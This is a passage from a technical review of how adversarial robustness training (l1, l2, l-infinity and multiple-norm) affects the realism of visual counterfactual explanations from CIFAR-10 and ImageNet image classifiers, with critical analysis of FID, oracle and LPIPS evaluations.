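The robust classifier, which Boreiko and colleagues had fine-tuned against multiple norms, has lower target accuracy than most of the others, but the order reverses when other networks, used as oracles, classify the altered images. The robust classifier assigned 84% of its own altered images to the target class, compared with 99% for AlexNet, an early and comparatively simple network, and 95% for ConvNeXt, a large modern one. The four oracles placed between 66% and 76% of the robust classifier's images in the target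 class, but only between 28% and 54% of ConvNeXt's.

An oracle may share the weaknesses of the classifier it judges. ConvNeXt and Swin are both large, conventionally trained networks with about 87% accuracy on ImageNet. Swin accepted 54% of ConvNeXt's images and ConvNeXt accepted 64% of Swin's, while the robust network accepted 28% and 30% of these images. Changes that mislead one conventional network often mislead another, which would explain the difference. But the robust network classifies only 57.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, so it may also have missed real features.

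The method used to make the images can also distort the result. The randomly weighted network assigned none of its altered images to the target class, yet the oracles assigned 14% to 23% of them to that class. The generator was also using gradients from the robust classifier, rotated to within 30 degrees of the tested network's own gradient. When Väth and colleagues removed the robust classifier's gradients, the oracles assigned 4% or less of the images to the target class. They recommend discarding any image that the tested classifier doesn't assign to the target.

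Results also depend on which target classes the researcher picks. With less closely related targets, which could mean turning an animal into food, the oracles accepted only 45% to 54% of the robust classifier's images. Oracle scores are therefore comparable only if they are measured on the same pairs of classes.

Väth and colleagues also report LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal activations and meant to track perceived difference. The average LPIPS between original and altered images is lowest for the random network, at 0.26, and highest for the robust classifier, at 0.38. Väth and colleagues suggest that fooling a classifier takes less visible change than actually changing the class, so a low LPIPS does not indicate a good counterfactual. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) makes a related point with a face on the border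 between "smiling" and "serious". A clear change to the mouth is easier to understand than a faint combination of unrelated pixels with the same effect, even if the faint change is smaller.

### Scores from adversarially trained networks

Inception-V3 and the usual LPIPS networks are not adversarially trained, so an adversarial change can shift their features much as it shifts those of the classifier under test. An altered cat image can then have the feature statistics of dog images without looking like a dog. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* therefore also reports R-FID and R-LPIPS, which use the same formulas as FID and LPIPS but take features from an adversarially trained network.

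The paper adds a score of its own, the semantic margin, for single images. It uses the features of an adversarially trained Inception-V3 to find the 16 nearest training images of the target class and the 16 nearest from any other class. The margin is

$$m = d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{target}}$$

where each d is the average distance to the 16 images. If an altered cat lies at an average distance of 7 from the nearest dogs and 9 from the nearest animals that aren't dogs, its margin as a dog is 2. A negative margin means that the image still lies closer to other classes.

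The paper compares five ways of explaining ordinary classifiers on photographs of animal faces, not on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. All five search through the internal codes of an image generator, and they differ in how they treat distance:

| Method | Reaches target | FID | R-FID | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE: penalises pixel distance | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| VSGD: no distance penalty | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
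| RSGD: geometry from pixel distance | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C: geometry from the classifier's features | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| PCG: geometry from robust features | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

REVISE changes the classifier's answer most often and has the worst margin. It ranks ahead of VSGD on ordinary FID but behind it on R-FID. The wider gaps in the R-FID column are weaker evidence than they look. FID and R-FID use different features and so have different units, which means only the order within each column can be compared safely.

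PCG is the paper's own method, and it searches using the features of an adversarially trained network. The evaluation uses a different network with the same kind of training, which may favour PCG. The paper's manifold alignment score illustrates this concern. It is the share of a change that follows directions in which the generator can vary the picture, and the paper computes it with pixels, with ordinary features and with robust features. RSGD scores highest with pixels (0.82, against 0.21 with robust features), RSGD-C with ordinary features (0.84) and PCG with robust features (0.91), so each method does best with the geometry closest to the one it searched in. A comparison of training threat models could have the same bias, since an evaluation network trained against l2 changes may favour the counterfactuals of classifiers trained against l2 changes.

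### Comparing gradients with a diffusion model

One can also test a classifier without making counterfactuals, by comparing its gradient with scores estimated by a diffusion model. The score of a distribution of images is the gradient of its log-density with respect to the pixels, which is the direction that makes a picture more probable fastest. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier's gradient is the score for the target class minus the score for images in general: ∇ log p(k | x) = ∇ log q_k(x) − ∇ log q(x), where q is the density of images of all classes together. The similarity between a real classifier's gradient and a diffusion model's score can be measured by, for instance, the cosine of the angle between them. Two unrelated directions among the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so even a modest similarity is well above chance. If the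 comparison uses only the score for images in general, a high similarity suggests that the gradient leads towards realistic pictures, but not that it leads towards the target class. The comparison also depends on the accuracy of the diffusion model, and it covers only the first step away from the starting image, while a counterfactual may end up far from it.

### Which measure bears on which property

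Sevellec and colleagues say that papers seldom report validity, plausibility and computing requirements together. One measure is rarely enough, because several of those in the table give a good or arbitrary score to an image that has hardly changed.

| Measure | Class specificity | Realism | If the image hardly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | no | no | can be near 100% for an ordinary classifier |
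| FID, ordinary test images as starts | no | yes, for a whole set | very good score, so evidence of neither |
| FID, out-distribution starts | indirectly | yes, for a whole set | poor score |
| FID or R-FID against target-class photographs | partly | yes, for a whole set | poor score |
| People: "realistic" | no | yes | good score, so evidence of neither |
| People: "meaningful features" | yes | no | poor score |
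| Localisation against object masks | no | only by detecting disturbed backgrounds | arbitrary score, so evidence of neither |
| Oracle target accuracy | yes, if the oracle doesn't share the classifier's weaknesses | no | poor score, unless the change also misleads the oracle |
| LPIPS and R-LPIPS to the original | no | no | very good score, so evidence of neither |
| Semantic margin | yes | partly | usually negative |
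| Gradient compared with a diffusion score | only with the target class's score | partly | not applicable, since it needs no altered image |

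## What happened when seven CIFAR-10 classifiers were compared directly?

Earlier studies had shown that l2 adversarial training gives readable changes, but none had asked which other kinds of robustness do so too. Boreiko and colleagues put the question to seven CIFAR-10 networks, most of them already public, that cover all four training families and ordinary training:

| Classifier | Training | Network |
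|---|---|---|
| BiT-M | ordinary, with no robustness training | ResNet-50 |
| HenC | against common corruptions | ResNeXt-29 |
| RST-s | with random noise only | WRN-28-10 |
| PAT | against the worst change within a perceptual distance | ResNet-50 |
| GU | against l2 changes of 0.5, with extra data | WRN-70-16 |
| GU+FT | as GU, then multiple-norm fine-tuning | WRN-70-16 |
| RATIO | against l2 changes of 0.5, and also on pictures of no class | WRN-34-10 |

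WRN stands for wide residual network, a common design in which the two numbers give the depth and width. Every classifier had the same targets and the same generation budget, an l2 distance of 2.5. The next table lists the results from best to worst average FID. Robust accuracy is measured on the first 1,000 test images for l2 changes of at most 0.5.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | l2 robust accuracy | In-distribution FID | Out-distribution FID | Average FID |
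|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATIO | 94.0% | 79.9% | 12.2 | 26.0 | 19.1 |
| GU+FT | 90.8% | 79.2% | 11.9 | 41.2 | 26.7 |
| RST-s | 87.9% | 71.4% | 10.3 | 50.7 | 30.5 |
| PAT | 82.4% | 62.4% | 18.8 | 49.0 | 33.9 |
| GU | 94.7% | 81.7% | 15.8 | 53.9 | 34.9 |
| HenC | 95.8% | 0.1% | 37.9 | 67.2 | 52.6 |
| BiT-M | 97.4% | 0.0% | 55.4 | 83.9 | 69.7 |

This comparison uses the l2 results because the l2 averages agree with their two parts to within 0.2, while two of the l1.5 averages do not. A shorter workshop version by Boreiko and colleagues has the same two l1.5 figures, so the error is in the original table.

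### What the altered pictures looked like

Boreiko and colleagues judged the images by eye and found that BiT-M and HenC produced no meaningful counterfactuals, although both became highly confident in the target class. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists what appears to be the same HenC network with 89.1% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the kind of task it was trained for, against 73.5% for a plainly trained network. HenC's resistance to corruptions such as blur and fog evidently did not make its counterfactuals meaningful.

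RATIO, GU and GU+FT, the three networks with the highest l2 robust accuracy, produced the best counterfactuals, and those from RATIO and GU+FT looked the most realistic. RST-s was trained without attacks and still has 71.4% robust accuracy against l2 attacks, but its counterfactuals barely differ from the originals and show few features of the target class. PAT is less robust to l2 attacks than RST-s, and its counterfactuals change visibly but have strong artefacts that make them less realistic.

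The published examples are few: a car changed into a truck, a frog changed into a cat, and a picture of none of the ten classes changed into a cat, alongside a set of randomly chosen counterfactuals. The car is an awkward test case. Each classifier's confidence in "truck" before anyone had altered the picture was:

| BiT-M | HenC | GU | RST-s | PAT | RATIO | GU+FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

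Four of the seven networks already classified the car as a truck, so the search only strengthened their predictions, whereas BiT-M and HenC had to change theirs. The two networks with the most realistic images also started closest to the target. This may be a coincidence, or the photograph may look a little like a truck, in which case the robust networks were responding to a feature a person could also see. Either way, the row of trucks is a less even comparison than it appears, and the frog is probably the fairer example.

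### How far FID supports the verdict

FID supports the broadest conclusion. HenC and BiT-M score 18 and 35 points worse than the worst of the other five classifiers, and these gaps are far too large to be explained by chance or small differences in setup.

Among those five, the link between l2 robust accuracy and average FID is less clear. RATIO, GU+FT, RST-s and PAT rank in the same order on both measures, but GU has the highest robust accuracy and the worst average FID. With GU included, the rank correlation is exactly zero. Five networks are too few to tell whether GU is an exception or the matching order of the other four is chance. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that high l2 robustness is not the only factor.

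FID ranks both RST-s and PAT above GU, although Boreiko and colleagues judged GU's pictures better than either's. PAT's in-distribution FID is worse than GU's (18.8 against 15.8), which matches their judgment, and PAT leads on average only because of its out-distribution score. That lead is tiny, and with an l1.5 budget PAT falls slightly behind GU, at 33.0 against 32.4.

That reading doesn't work for RST-s, because it beats GU in both columns. Boreiko and colleagues treat its high out-distribution score of 50.7 as the sign of trouble, but by that standard GU's score of 53.9 should count against it too.

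The table doesn't give a score for the unchanged out-distribution starting pictures. BiT-M's 62.7 with an l1.5 budget is a rough substitute, because BiT-M barely changed the pictures in that setting. Measured from there, RST-s improved the starting pictures by about 12 points, GU by about 9 and RATIO by about 37. This baseline is only a guess, since even faint adversarial noise can shift the features that FID uses. Still, the comparison suggests that GU's out-distribution pictures were not much closer to CIFAR-10 photographs than those of RST-s.

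These scores can also vary between comparisons. The same paper reports the l1.5 counterfactuals of GU+FT twice, once in this comparison and once with a different group of classifiers, and the average FID is 26.3 in one and 28.8 in the other, for the same classifier and radius. An ensemble of the compared classifiers picks the targets, so a different group may have led to different targets, though Boreiko and colleagues do not give the reason. This 2.5-point gap makes the 4.4-point spread between RST-s, PAT and GU look small.

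The judgment on noise and perceptual training therefore rests mainly on the researchers' own visual inspection of the images. The user study covered a single ImageNet classifier, so no outside panel rated the seven CIFAR-10 networks. The researchers also had a stake in the outcome, since two of the five had created RATIO and two had developed the fine-tuning method behind GU+FT, the two networks that came out on top. FID also ranks these two first, so favouritism is an unlikely explanation for their lead. FID doesn't similarly support the ranking of GU above RST-s and PAT, so a blind rating by outsiders would have been useful there.

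### RATIO's training and where its lead comes from

RATIO has by far the best average, so it matters what sets it apart. The name stands for "Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution". Augustin and colleagues wanted a classifier that withstands attacks on ordinary pictures and also stays unsure about pictures that belong to none of its classes. Their training objective has one term for each aim:

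$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 0.5} L\big(y, f(x+\delta)\big)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 1} L\big(u, f(z+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand term is ordinary adversarial training on labelled images x. In the right-hand term, z is an image from outside the ten classes, and u is the uniform distribution over those classes. λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The attack on z searches for the change, up to an l2 distance of 1, that moves the classifier's output furthest from u.

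With ten classes, predicting 10% for each class gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.30 against u. Suppose the attack finds a change that makes the classifier 91% sure of "cat" and leaves 1% for each of the other nine classes. The loss rises to 4.15, and the training step adjusts the network to be less sure on that input. After enough such steps, the classifier should be unsure about z and everything near it.

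This affects counterfactuals that start from images outside the classes. Without the second term, a classifier may reach full confidence in "cat" after a short move in some odd direction, which leaves almost no gradient for the search to follow. RATIO's training removes such shortcuts up to a distance of 1, so the search has to go further and is more likely to produce something that resembles a cat.

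Augustin and colleagues compared RATIO with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found the counterfactuals very similar. Both kinds of network added features of the target class. There were also failures, some involving cars and trucks and others in which confidence became high with no visible feature of the target class. RATIO's second term clearly improved the classifier's confidence on unfamiliar pictures. Augustin and colleagues used a ResNet-50, not the WRN-34-10 that Boreiko and colleagues tested.

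The table fits that account. On ordinary test images, RATIO's in-distribution FID of 12.2 is slightly worse than GU+FT's 11.9 and RST-s's 10.3. Its whole advantage over GU+FT comes from out-distribution images, the case its second term trains for, where it scores 26.0 against 41.2. RATIO's first place is therefore better evidence for training on out-distribution images than for l2 adversarial training itself.

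The match is even closer because RATIO's training pictures z and the 10,000 out-distribution starts both came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Whether any of the 10,000 were used in RATIO's training depends on how many pictures the training drew. If it drew 5 million at random, for example, it would have included about 600 of them. Sharing individual pictures matters less than sharing the same kind of picture, though, because RATIO is the only one of the seven explicitly trained to have low confidence on pictures like these, and the average FID does not adjust for this. GU and RST-s also trained on extra pictures, and Tiny Images was the usual source for them, so RATIO may not be the only classifier trained on pictures from this collection. A fairer test would start from randomly drawn photographs that none of the seven could have seen, since the first 10,000 files of a collection may not represent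 the rest.

### What else differed between the seven

The seven networks came from different projects and differed in almost every respect. Ideally, a comparison of training methods would vary only the training.

Size is the most obvious difference. The number of weights in a wide residual network grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, which gives GU about five times as many weights as RATIO and about six times as many as RST-s. The training data differed too. BiT-M is a pre-trained network that was later adapted to CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues list GU's recipe both with and without extra data, on the same size of network, and the results show how much the data can matter:

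| Network | Clean accuracy | l2 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GU's recipe, WRN-70-16, no extra data | 90.90% | 74.50% |
| GU's recipe, WRN-70-16, extra data | 94.74% | 80.53% |
| RATIO, ResNet-50 | 91.08% | 72.91% |
| RATIO, WRN-34-10 | 92.23% | 76.25% |
| RATIO, WRN-34-10, extra data | 93.96% | 78.79% |

The clean accuracies of GU and RATIO suggest that Boreiko and colleagues used the versions trained with extra data. Extra data adds 6 points to GU's robust accuracy, and a bigger network plus extra data adds about 6 to RATIO's. How much either factor improves the counterfactuals is unknown, but the gap in robust accuracy between RST-s and PAT is only 9 points, so network size and extra data could account for a good part of that gap.

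The comparison also includes too few networks of each type to generalize about training methods. Noise training, perceptual training and corruption training are each represented by one network. The three l2-trained networks have average FIDs from 19.1 to 34.9, and the scores of RST-s and PAT both fall within that range. Since networks trained against l2 changes can differ by almost 16 points, one noise-trained network is weak evidence about noise training in general. Another with a different noise level or a larger architecture might have scored anywhere in the same range. None of the seven classifiers was trained only against l1 or l-infinity changes. Boreiko and colleagues trained some of those separately, on a single small network design.

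GU and GU+FT are the one pair in which most of this is held fixed. They share a network, its starting weights and the extra data, and differ only in the short round of fine-tuning. It cost some accuracy and a little l2 robustness, and raised robust accuracy against l1 changes of 12 from 33.4% to 58.0%. The images improved for every generation budget:

| Generation budget | GU, average FID | GU+FT, average FID |
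|---|---|---|
| l1, radius 20 | 51.3 | 31.5 |
| l1.5, radius 6 | 32.4 | 26.3 |
| l2, radius 2.5 | 34.9 | 26.7 |

GU+FT is less l2-robust than GU but makes better l2 counterfactuals. This is the best evidence in the comparison that the training threat model itself affects how the changes look. But fine-tuning also adds training, which could account for some of the difference. Giving GU the same number of extra rounds against l2 changes alone would have separated the effect of the threat model from the effect of more training.

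In the l1 row, GU's 51.3 is barely better than the 52.3 of BiT-M, which has no robustness, and PAT, RST-s and HenC are also within three points of BiT-M. Only RATIO, at 41.1, and GU+FT do clearly better. Anyone who had compared the classifiers only under an l1 budget would have concluded that most robust training makes no difference to the realism of counterfactuals. A classifier that produces realistic images under one generation budget may not do so under another, and the l2 budget of 2.5 happens to suit networks trained on l2 attacks.

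### Whether anyone has repeated it

The comparison does not seem to have been repeated with newer classifiers, though many are available. In the list by Croce and colleagues, GU ranks fifth among the CIFAR-10 networks trained for l2 robustness. The leader, from 2023, has the same size of network and reaches 84.97% robust accuracy and 95.54% clean accuracy. Its greater l2 robustness gives little reason to expect better counterfactuals than GU's, because GU was the most robust classifier in the seven-way comparison but far from the best on FID.

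Later studies have varied other things. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack, including lp changes, colour shifts, small spatial distortions and perceptual attacks, each at 20 strengths, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. All 16 networks did worse than random guessing against the worst of these attacks. This is a far broader comparison of training threat models than the seven-classifier study, but it measures only accuracy under attack and doesn't examine the perturbations themselves. Sevellec and colleagues compared several methods of making counterfactuals, using one fixed classifier for each image collection. Their design helps in choosing a method, but it can't show how training affects the counterfactuals because each image collection has only one classifier.

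## Do the norm and the radius used in training matter?

The seven networks in the previous comparison differed in much more than their threat models. In an appendix to the same work, Boreiko and colleagues removed most of the other differences by training seven CIFAR-10 networks with the same small architecture, PreActResNet-18, and varying only the training attack. They trained five networks against l2 changes with radii of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, one against l1 changes with a radius of 12, and one against l-infinity changes with a radius of 8/255. They then generated counterfactuals for each network with the same budgets as before, an l2 distance of 2.5 or an l1.5 distance of 6.

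### Seven CIFAR-10 networks of one design

The FID columns are for the l2 counterfactuals. The robust accuracies are for l1 changes of at most 12 and l2 changes of at most 0.5.

| Training threat model | Clean accuracy | l1 robust accuracy | l2 robust accuracy | In-distribution FID | Out-distribution FID | Average FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, 0.1 | 91.6% | 9.8% | 61.8% | 21.3 | 47.2 | 34.3 |
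| l2, 0.25 | 90.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% | 18.2 | 44.7 | 31.4 |
| l2, 0.5 | 88.8% | 25.7% | 68.6% | 16.3 | 47.1 | 31.7 |
| l2, 0.75 | 84.8% | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.0 | 49.6 | 32.3 |
| l2, 1 | 80.6% | 44.0% | 65.3% | 13.7 | 50.1 | 31.9 |
| l1, 12 | 87.1% | 60.1% | 64.9% | 20.1 | 48.7 | 34.4 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 82.8% | 7.1% | 59.9% | 20.2 | 60.7 | 40.5 |

Boreiko and colleagues inspected the images and thought an l2 radius of 0.1 was too small. Radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gave similar-looking results, and artefacts increased again at radius 1 and with l-infinity training. They thought the l1 network's images were the best of the seven, at least among the examples they printed. GU+FT, the multiple-norm network from the previous comparison, looked better still, but it is much larger and was trained on extra data.

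FID scores match the visual judgments on little besides l-infinity training. The l1 network and the network with radius 0.1 have nearly identical average scores, 34.4 and 34.3, although one looked best and the other too weak. The five l2 networks' scores differ by at most 2.9 points, not much more than the 2.5-point difference between GU+FT's scores in two tables. With the l1.5 budget, the l1 network scores 31.2, the same as the l2 network with radius 0.5 and worse than the one with radius 0.25, which scores 29.9.

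The average FID stays flat because, as the training radius grows from 0.25 to 1, the in-distribution FID improves from 18.2 to 13.7 while the out-distribution FID worsens from 44.7 to 50.1. This is likely because the generation budget stays at 2.5. With a larger training radius, an image must change more to reach the same confidence, so the fixed budget may do less damage to an ordinary photograph but also move an unrelated picture less far towards the target class.

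Robust accuracy against l1 changes matches the visual judgments more closely than robust accuracy against l2 changes. The two networks with the least l1 robustness, at 7.1% and 9.8%, both produced disappointing pictures, while the l1 network has 60.1% and GU+FT has 58.0%. The network with radius 1 is an exception, with 44.0% and visible artefacts. This is weak evidence at most, because there is only one network per setting and a handful of printed pictures.

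### Six ImageNet networks

The ImageNet ablation uses six ResNet-50 networks. Three already existed: an ordinary one, one trained against l2 changes of 3 and one trained against l-infinity changes of 4/255. Boreiko and colleagues made the other three by fine-tuning, or briefly continuing the training with a different attack. The table lists robust accuracy for l1 changes of 255 and l2 changes of 2.

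| Network | Clean accuracy | l1 robust accuracy | l2 robust accuracy | Average FID, l1.5 budget | Average FID, l2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 29.8 | 40.1 |
| l2 | 57.9% | 13.0% | 45.7% | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| l2, then 3 epochs against multiple norms | 57.5% | 25.5% | 44.6% | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| l2, then 1 epoch against l1 only | 56.9% | 29.2% | 40.3% | 16.3 | 19.0 |
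| l-infinity | 62.4% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| l-infinity, then 1 epoch against multiple norms | 57.6% | 22.6% | 44.5% | 15.1 | 15.6 |

Training against l-infinity changes helps a good deal compared with no robustness training, but l2 training helps more. One epoch (a single pass through the training images) of multiple-norm fine-tuning closed that gap and raised the l-infinity network's l2 robust accuracy from 18.3% to 44.5%. The l2 network gained almost nothing from fine-tuning with an l2 budget and 1.6 points with an l1.5 budget.

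These rows also help in judging whether fine-tuning improved GU's counterfactuals on CIFAR-10 merely by adding training. Here an extra epoch against l1 changes alone worsened the l2 network's l2 counterfactuals from 15.6 to 19.0, so more adversarial training does not improve counterfactuals for every choice of attack. A stricter control would train the l-infinity network for one more epoch against l-infinity changes.

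Training against l1 changes affects FID the same way in both image collections. With an l1.5 generation budget, the l1-trained network matches the l2-trained one. With an l2 budget, it is about 3 points worse, so here too the ranking depends on the budget.

### How multiple-norm fine-tuning works

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, introduced the method as a cheap way to make a network robust to l1, l2 and l-infinity changes together. It starts from a network that is already robust to one of them and repeats four steps:

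1. For the next batch of training images, pick either the l1 attack or the l-infinity attack at random.
2. Search for the worst change of each image within that attack's radius, using a few steps of Auto-PGD.
3. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the changed images.
4. Update a running average of the network's error rate under that attack.

The random choice favours the attack that the network handles worse. If the running error rates against the l1 and l-infinity attacks are e₁ and e∞, the method chooses the l1 attack with probability e₁/(e₁ + e∞). For example, Croce and Hein start one test with an l-infinity-trained network that has 48.1% robust accuracy against l-infinity changes and 7.7% against l1 changes. If its error rates on the training images were the same, the first batches would get the l1 attack 64% of the time. At the robust accuracies it reaches after fine-tuning,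 44.3% for l-infinity and 48.7% for l1, batches would get the l1 attack 48% of the time.

Croce and Hein found that three epochs of fine-tuning are enough on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. In their test, this scheme takes 160 seconds per epoch, while running all three attacks on every batch and training on the worst result takes 466. Both reach 42.2% accuracy against an attacker who may choose any of the three distances. However, fine-tuning an ordinary network gave low clean accuracy and uncompetitive robustness.

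The scheme never runs an l2 attack, and a linear classifier shows why it may not need one. Let m be the gap between the scores of the right class and a wrong one, and let w be the weights with which the colour values enter that gap. An l1 change of size ε₁ does most harm when it goes entirely into the value with the largest weight, so it lowers the gap by at most ε₁ max|wᵢ|. An l-infinity change moves every value and lowers the gap by at most ε∞ Σ|wᵢ|. If the classifier withstands both, neither quantity exceeds m, and therefore

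$$\|w\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\max_i |w_i| \,\sum_i |w_i|} \;\le\; \frac{m}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty}}$$

An l2 change of size ε₂ lowers the gap by at most ε₂‖w‖₂, so the classifier withstands every l2 change up to √(ε₁ε∞). With the usual CIFAR-10 radii of ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, this limit is about 0.61, above the usual l2 radius of 0.5. On ImageNet, with ε₁ = 255 and ε∞ = 4/255, it is 2.

Neural networks aren't linear, so Croce and Hein tested the idea by fine-tuning one network with several pairs of radii that had the same product, from (16/255, 6) to (4/255, 24). The resulting networks had similar l2 robustness.

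### Why several distances may leave fewer ways to cheat

In a linear classifier, there are two easy ways to raise the target's score without adding anything a person would recognise. One is to change a few colour values that have very large weights, and the other is to shift thousands of values slightly. The bounds above show that l1 training blocks the first way, because it limits the largest weight, and that l-infinity training blocks the second, because it limits the sum of the absolute weights.

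Suppose a linear classifier's scores for two classes differ by 1. If it only just withstands l-infinity changes of 8/255, it could put its whole weight, about 32, on a single colour value, and changing that value by 0.03 would close the gap. If it only just withstands l1 changes of 12, it could spread its weight evenly over all 3,072 values, with 1/12 on each, and changing every value by 1/255 would close the gap. A classifier that withstands both kinds of change can have neither weakness.

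Real networks are also vulnerable to attacks in norms they weren't trained against. Croce and Hein trained a small CIFAR-10 network from scratch against l-infinity changes, and it had 6.3% accuracy under l1 attack. The version trained against l1 had 22.1% under l-infinity attack. Training against both norms gave 53.0% under l1 attack and 43.0% under l-infinity attack.

The protection also extends, to a limited extent, to attacks outside the lp family. Croce and Hein tested eight such attacks, including coloured patches, picture frames, simulated fog and snow, and elastic distortion. Against the worst of the eight for each image, a network trained on both l1 and l-infinity kept 15.9% accuracy, compared with 8.6% for the l1 network, 8.0% for the perceptually trained PAT, 4.5% for the l2 network and 2.0% for the l-infinity network.

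*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests this argument more directly, with mixed results. It limits how far an l1 attack may move any one colour value and finds the tightest limit at which the attack keeps 95% of its success. For the l1 version of Auto-PGD, that limit was 32/255 against an l1-trained network. Against l-infinity-trained networks, the attack needed unlimited changes, as the argument predicts. But SLIDE, another l1 attack, needed limits of only 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet against the same networks.

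Boreiko and colleagues argue that multiple-norm networks produce good counterfactuals because they are robust to several norms at once. Their ablation doesn't test this mechanism, but the linear argument makes it plausible and the ImageNet rows are consistent with it.

### The training radius in BIGRoC

Ganz and Elad (2021), in *BIGRoC*, varied the training radius for a different task, improving pictures that an image generator has already made. Their method applies a few steps of PGD to the picture, using a robust classifier, to raise the probability of the picture's class within an l2 ball. They avoided an l-infinity budget because it lets every colour value change by the full amount, and in their examples it destroyed the structure of the picture.

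For the radius study they used CIFAR-10 pictures from one generator, WGAN-GP, whose unrefined FID is 22.32. Only the classifier changed:

| l2 training radius of the classifier | FID after refinement |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 19.71 |
| 0.25 | 18.79 |
| 0.5 | 16.28 |
| 1 | 15.87 |

Ganz and Elad list a generation radius of 5 for this generator, with colours on a scale from −1 to 1. That equals 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the budget Boreiko and colleagues used. The results improve with every increase in radius, as do the in-distribution scores in the CIFAR-10 ablation. Both tests start from pictures that already resemble CIFAR-10 photographs, which would explain the agreement. Neither the artefacts at radius 1 nor the worse out-distribution scores show up in BIGRoC's numbers, and a test of this kind may be unable to detect them.

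The 2.6-point gain from an ordinary classifier may reflect only adversarial shifts in the features used to compute FID, and it disappeared when the starting images were better. On ImageNet images from a strong diffusion model, an ordinary classifier worsened the FID from 2.97 to 3.19, while a robust one improved it to 2.53. In a survey covering 100 pairs of images, 56% of the 1,038 answers preferred the version refined with the robust classifier and 19% preferred the original. The survey used a single classifier, with a training radius of 3, so it doesn't show which radius is best.

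### When the threat model stays the same

Recent work shows that much depends on factors other than the norm and radius. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with a joint energy-based model, which uses a classifier's scores to measure how probable an image is. A high score for any class means low "energy", and real photographs should have low energy.

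Their training therefore has a second term. The network starts from out-distribution pictures and follows its own gradient to make them look like members of the classes. It then learns to tell the results from real photographs. Where RATIO's second term only teaches the network to be unsure about unfamiliar pictures, this one teaches it what its own fakes get wrong. On CIFAR-10, three networks of the same design compare as follows, with robust accuracy for l2 changes of 0.5:

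| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training alone | 92.4% | 75.7% | 28.4 |
| RATIO | 92.2% | 76.3% | 22.0 |
| adversarial training with the energy term | 91.9% | 75.8% | 9.1 |

The robust accuracies are within a point of one another, while the FID differs by a factor of three. In the ablation by Boreiko and colleagues, raising the l2 radius from 0.25 to 1 changed the average FID of counterfactuals by less than one point. The two FIDs come from different tasks, but the contrast suggests that once a classifier is trained with a reasonable radius, other parts of its training matter more than the exact radius.

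The ImageNet results of Yin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Among networks with adversarial training alone, a ResNet-50 with 40.0% robust accuracy against l2 changes of size 3 has an FID of 15.1, while a far larger network with 45.9% has an FID of 37.3. The worst score, 44.5, belongs to a ConvNeXt-Large trained against l-infinity changes. The results list zero generation steps for that network, so 44.5 is probably the score of the unmodified starting images, which would mean that following the network's gradient never improved them. With the energy term, the same network reaches 3.3, about the same as a specialised image generator. Its l2 robust accuracy also rose from 33.4% to 56.4%, so its threat model probably changed too, and the improvement can't be credited to the energy term alone.

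Yin and colleagues also compared counterfactuals at equal confidence. RATIO reached a confidence of 0.89 in the target class at a radius of 8, with an FID of 43.2 against photographs of that class. Their own network reached similar confidence at a radius of 4, with an FID of 25.5. RATIO tends to be underconfident, so unless Yin and colleagues rescaled the confidences, they changed its pictures more than necessary.

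Energy terms don't replace adversarial examples in training, though. JEM, an early joint energy-based model, has 40.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Yin and colleagues. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) addresses this weakness by adding adversarial examples to the energy training. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, which uses a classifier to correct a generator's unfinished images, removing adversarial training made the classifier's gradients unstable, and further corrections no longer helped consistently.

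High robust accuracy doesn't guarantee meaningful perturbations either. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* tests 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying l-infinity robustness by starting from random noise and following the gradient, with no limit on distance, until the network assigns a class 90% probability. Even the most robust networks assign to a class a vast range of images that people would not. The images generated from these networks begin to resemble a class only when the images the network assigns to that class vary in comparatively few ways.

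### Choosing a radius in practice

On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius between about 0.25 and 0.75 is large enough but not too large, and the customary 0.5 is a sensible default. BIGRoC's FID improved by 2.5 points when the radius rose from 0.25 to 0.5, but by only 0.4 when it rose from 0.5 to 1. Clean accuracy in the ablation was 90.8% at 0.25, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.6% at 1. These figures come from small and medium-sized networks, and a larger one might tolerate a larger radius.

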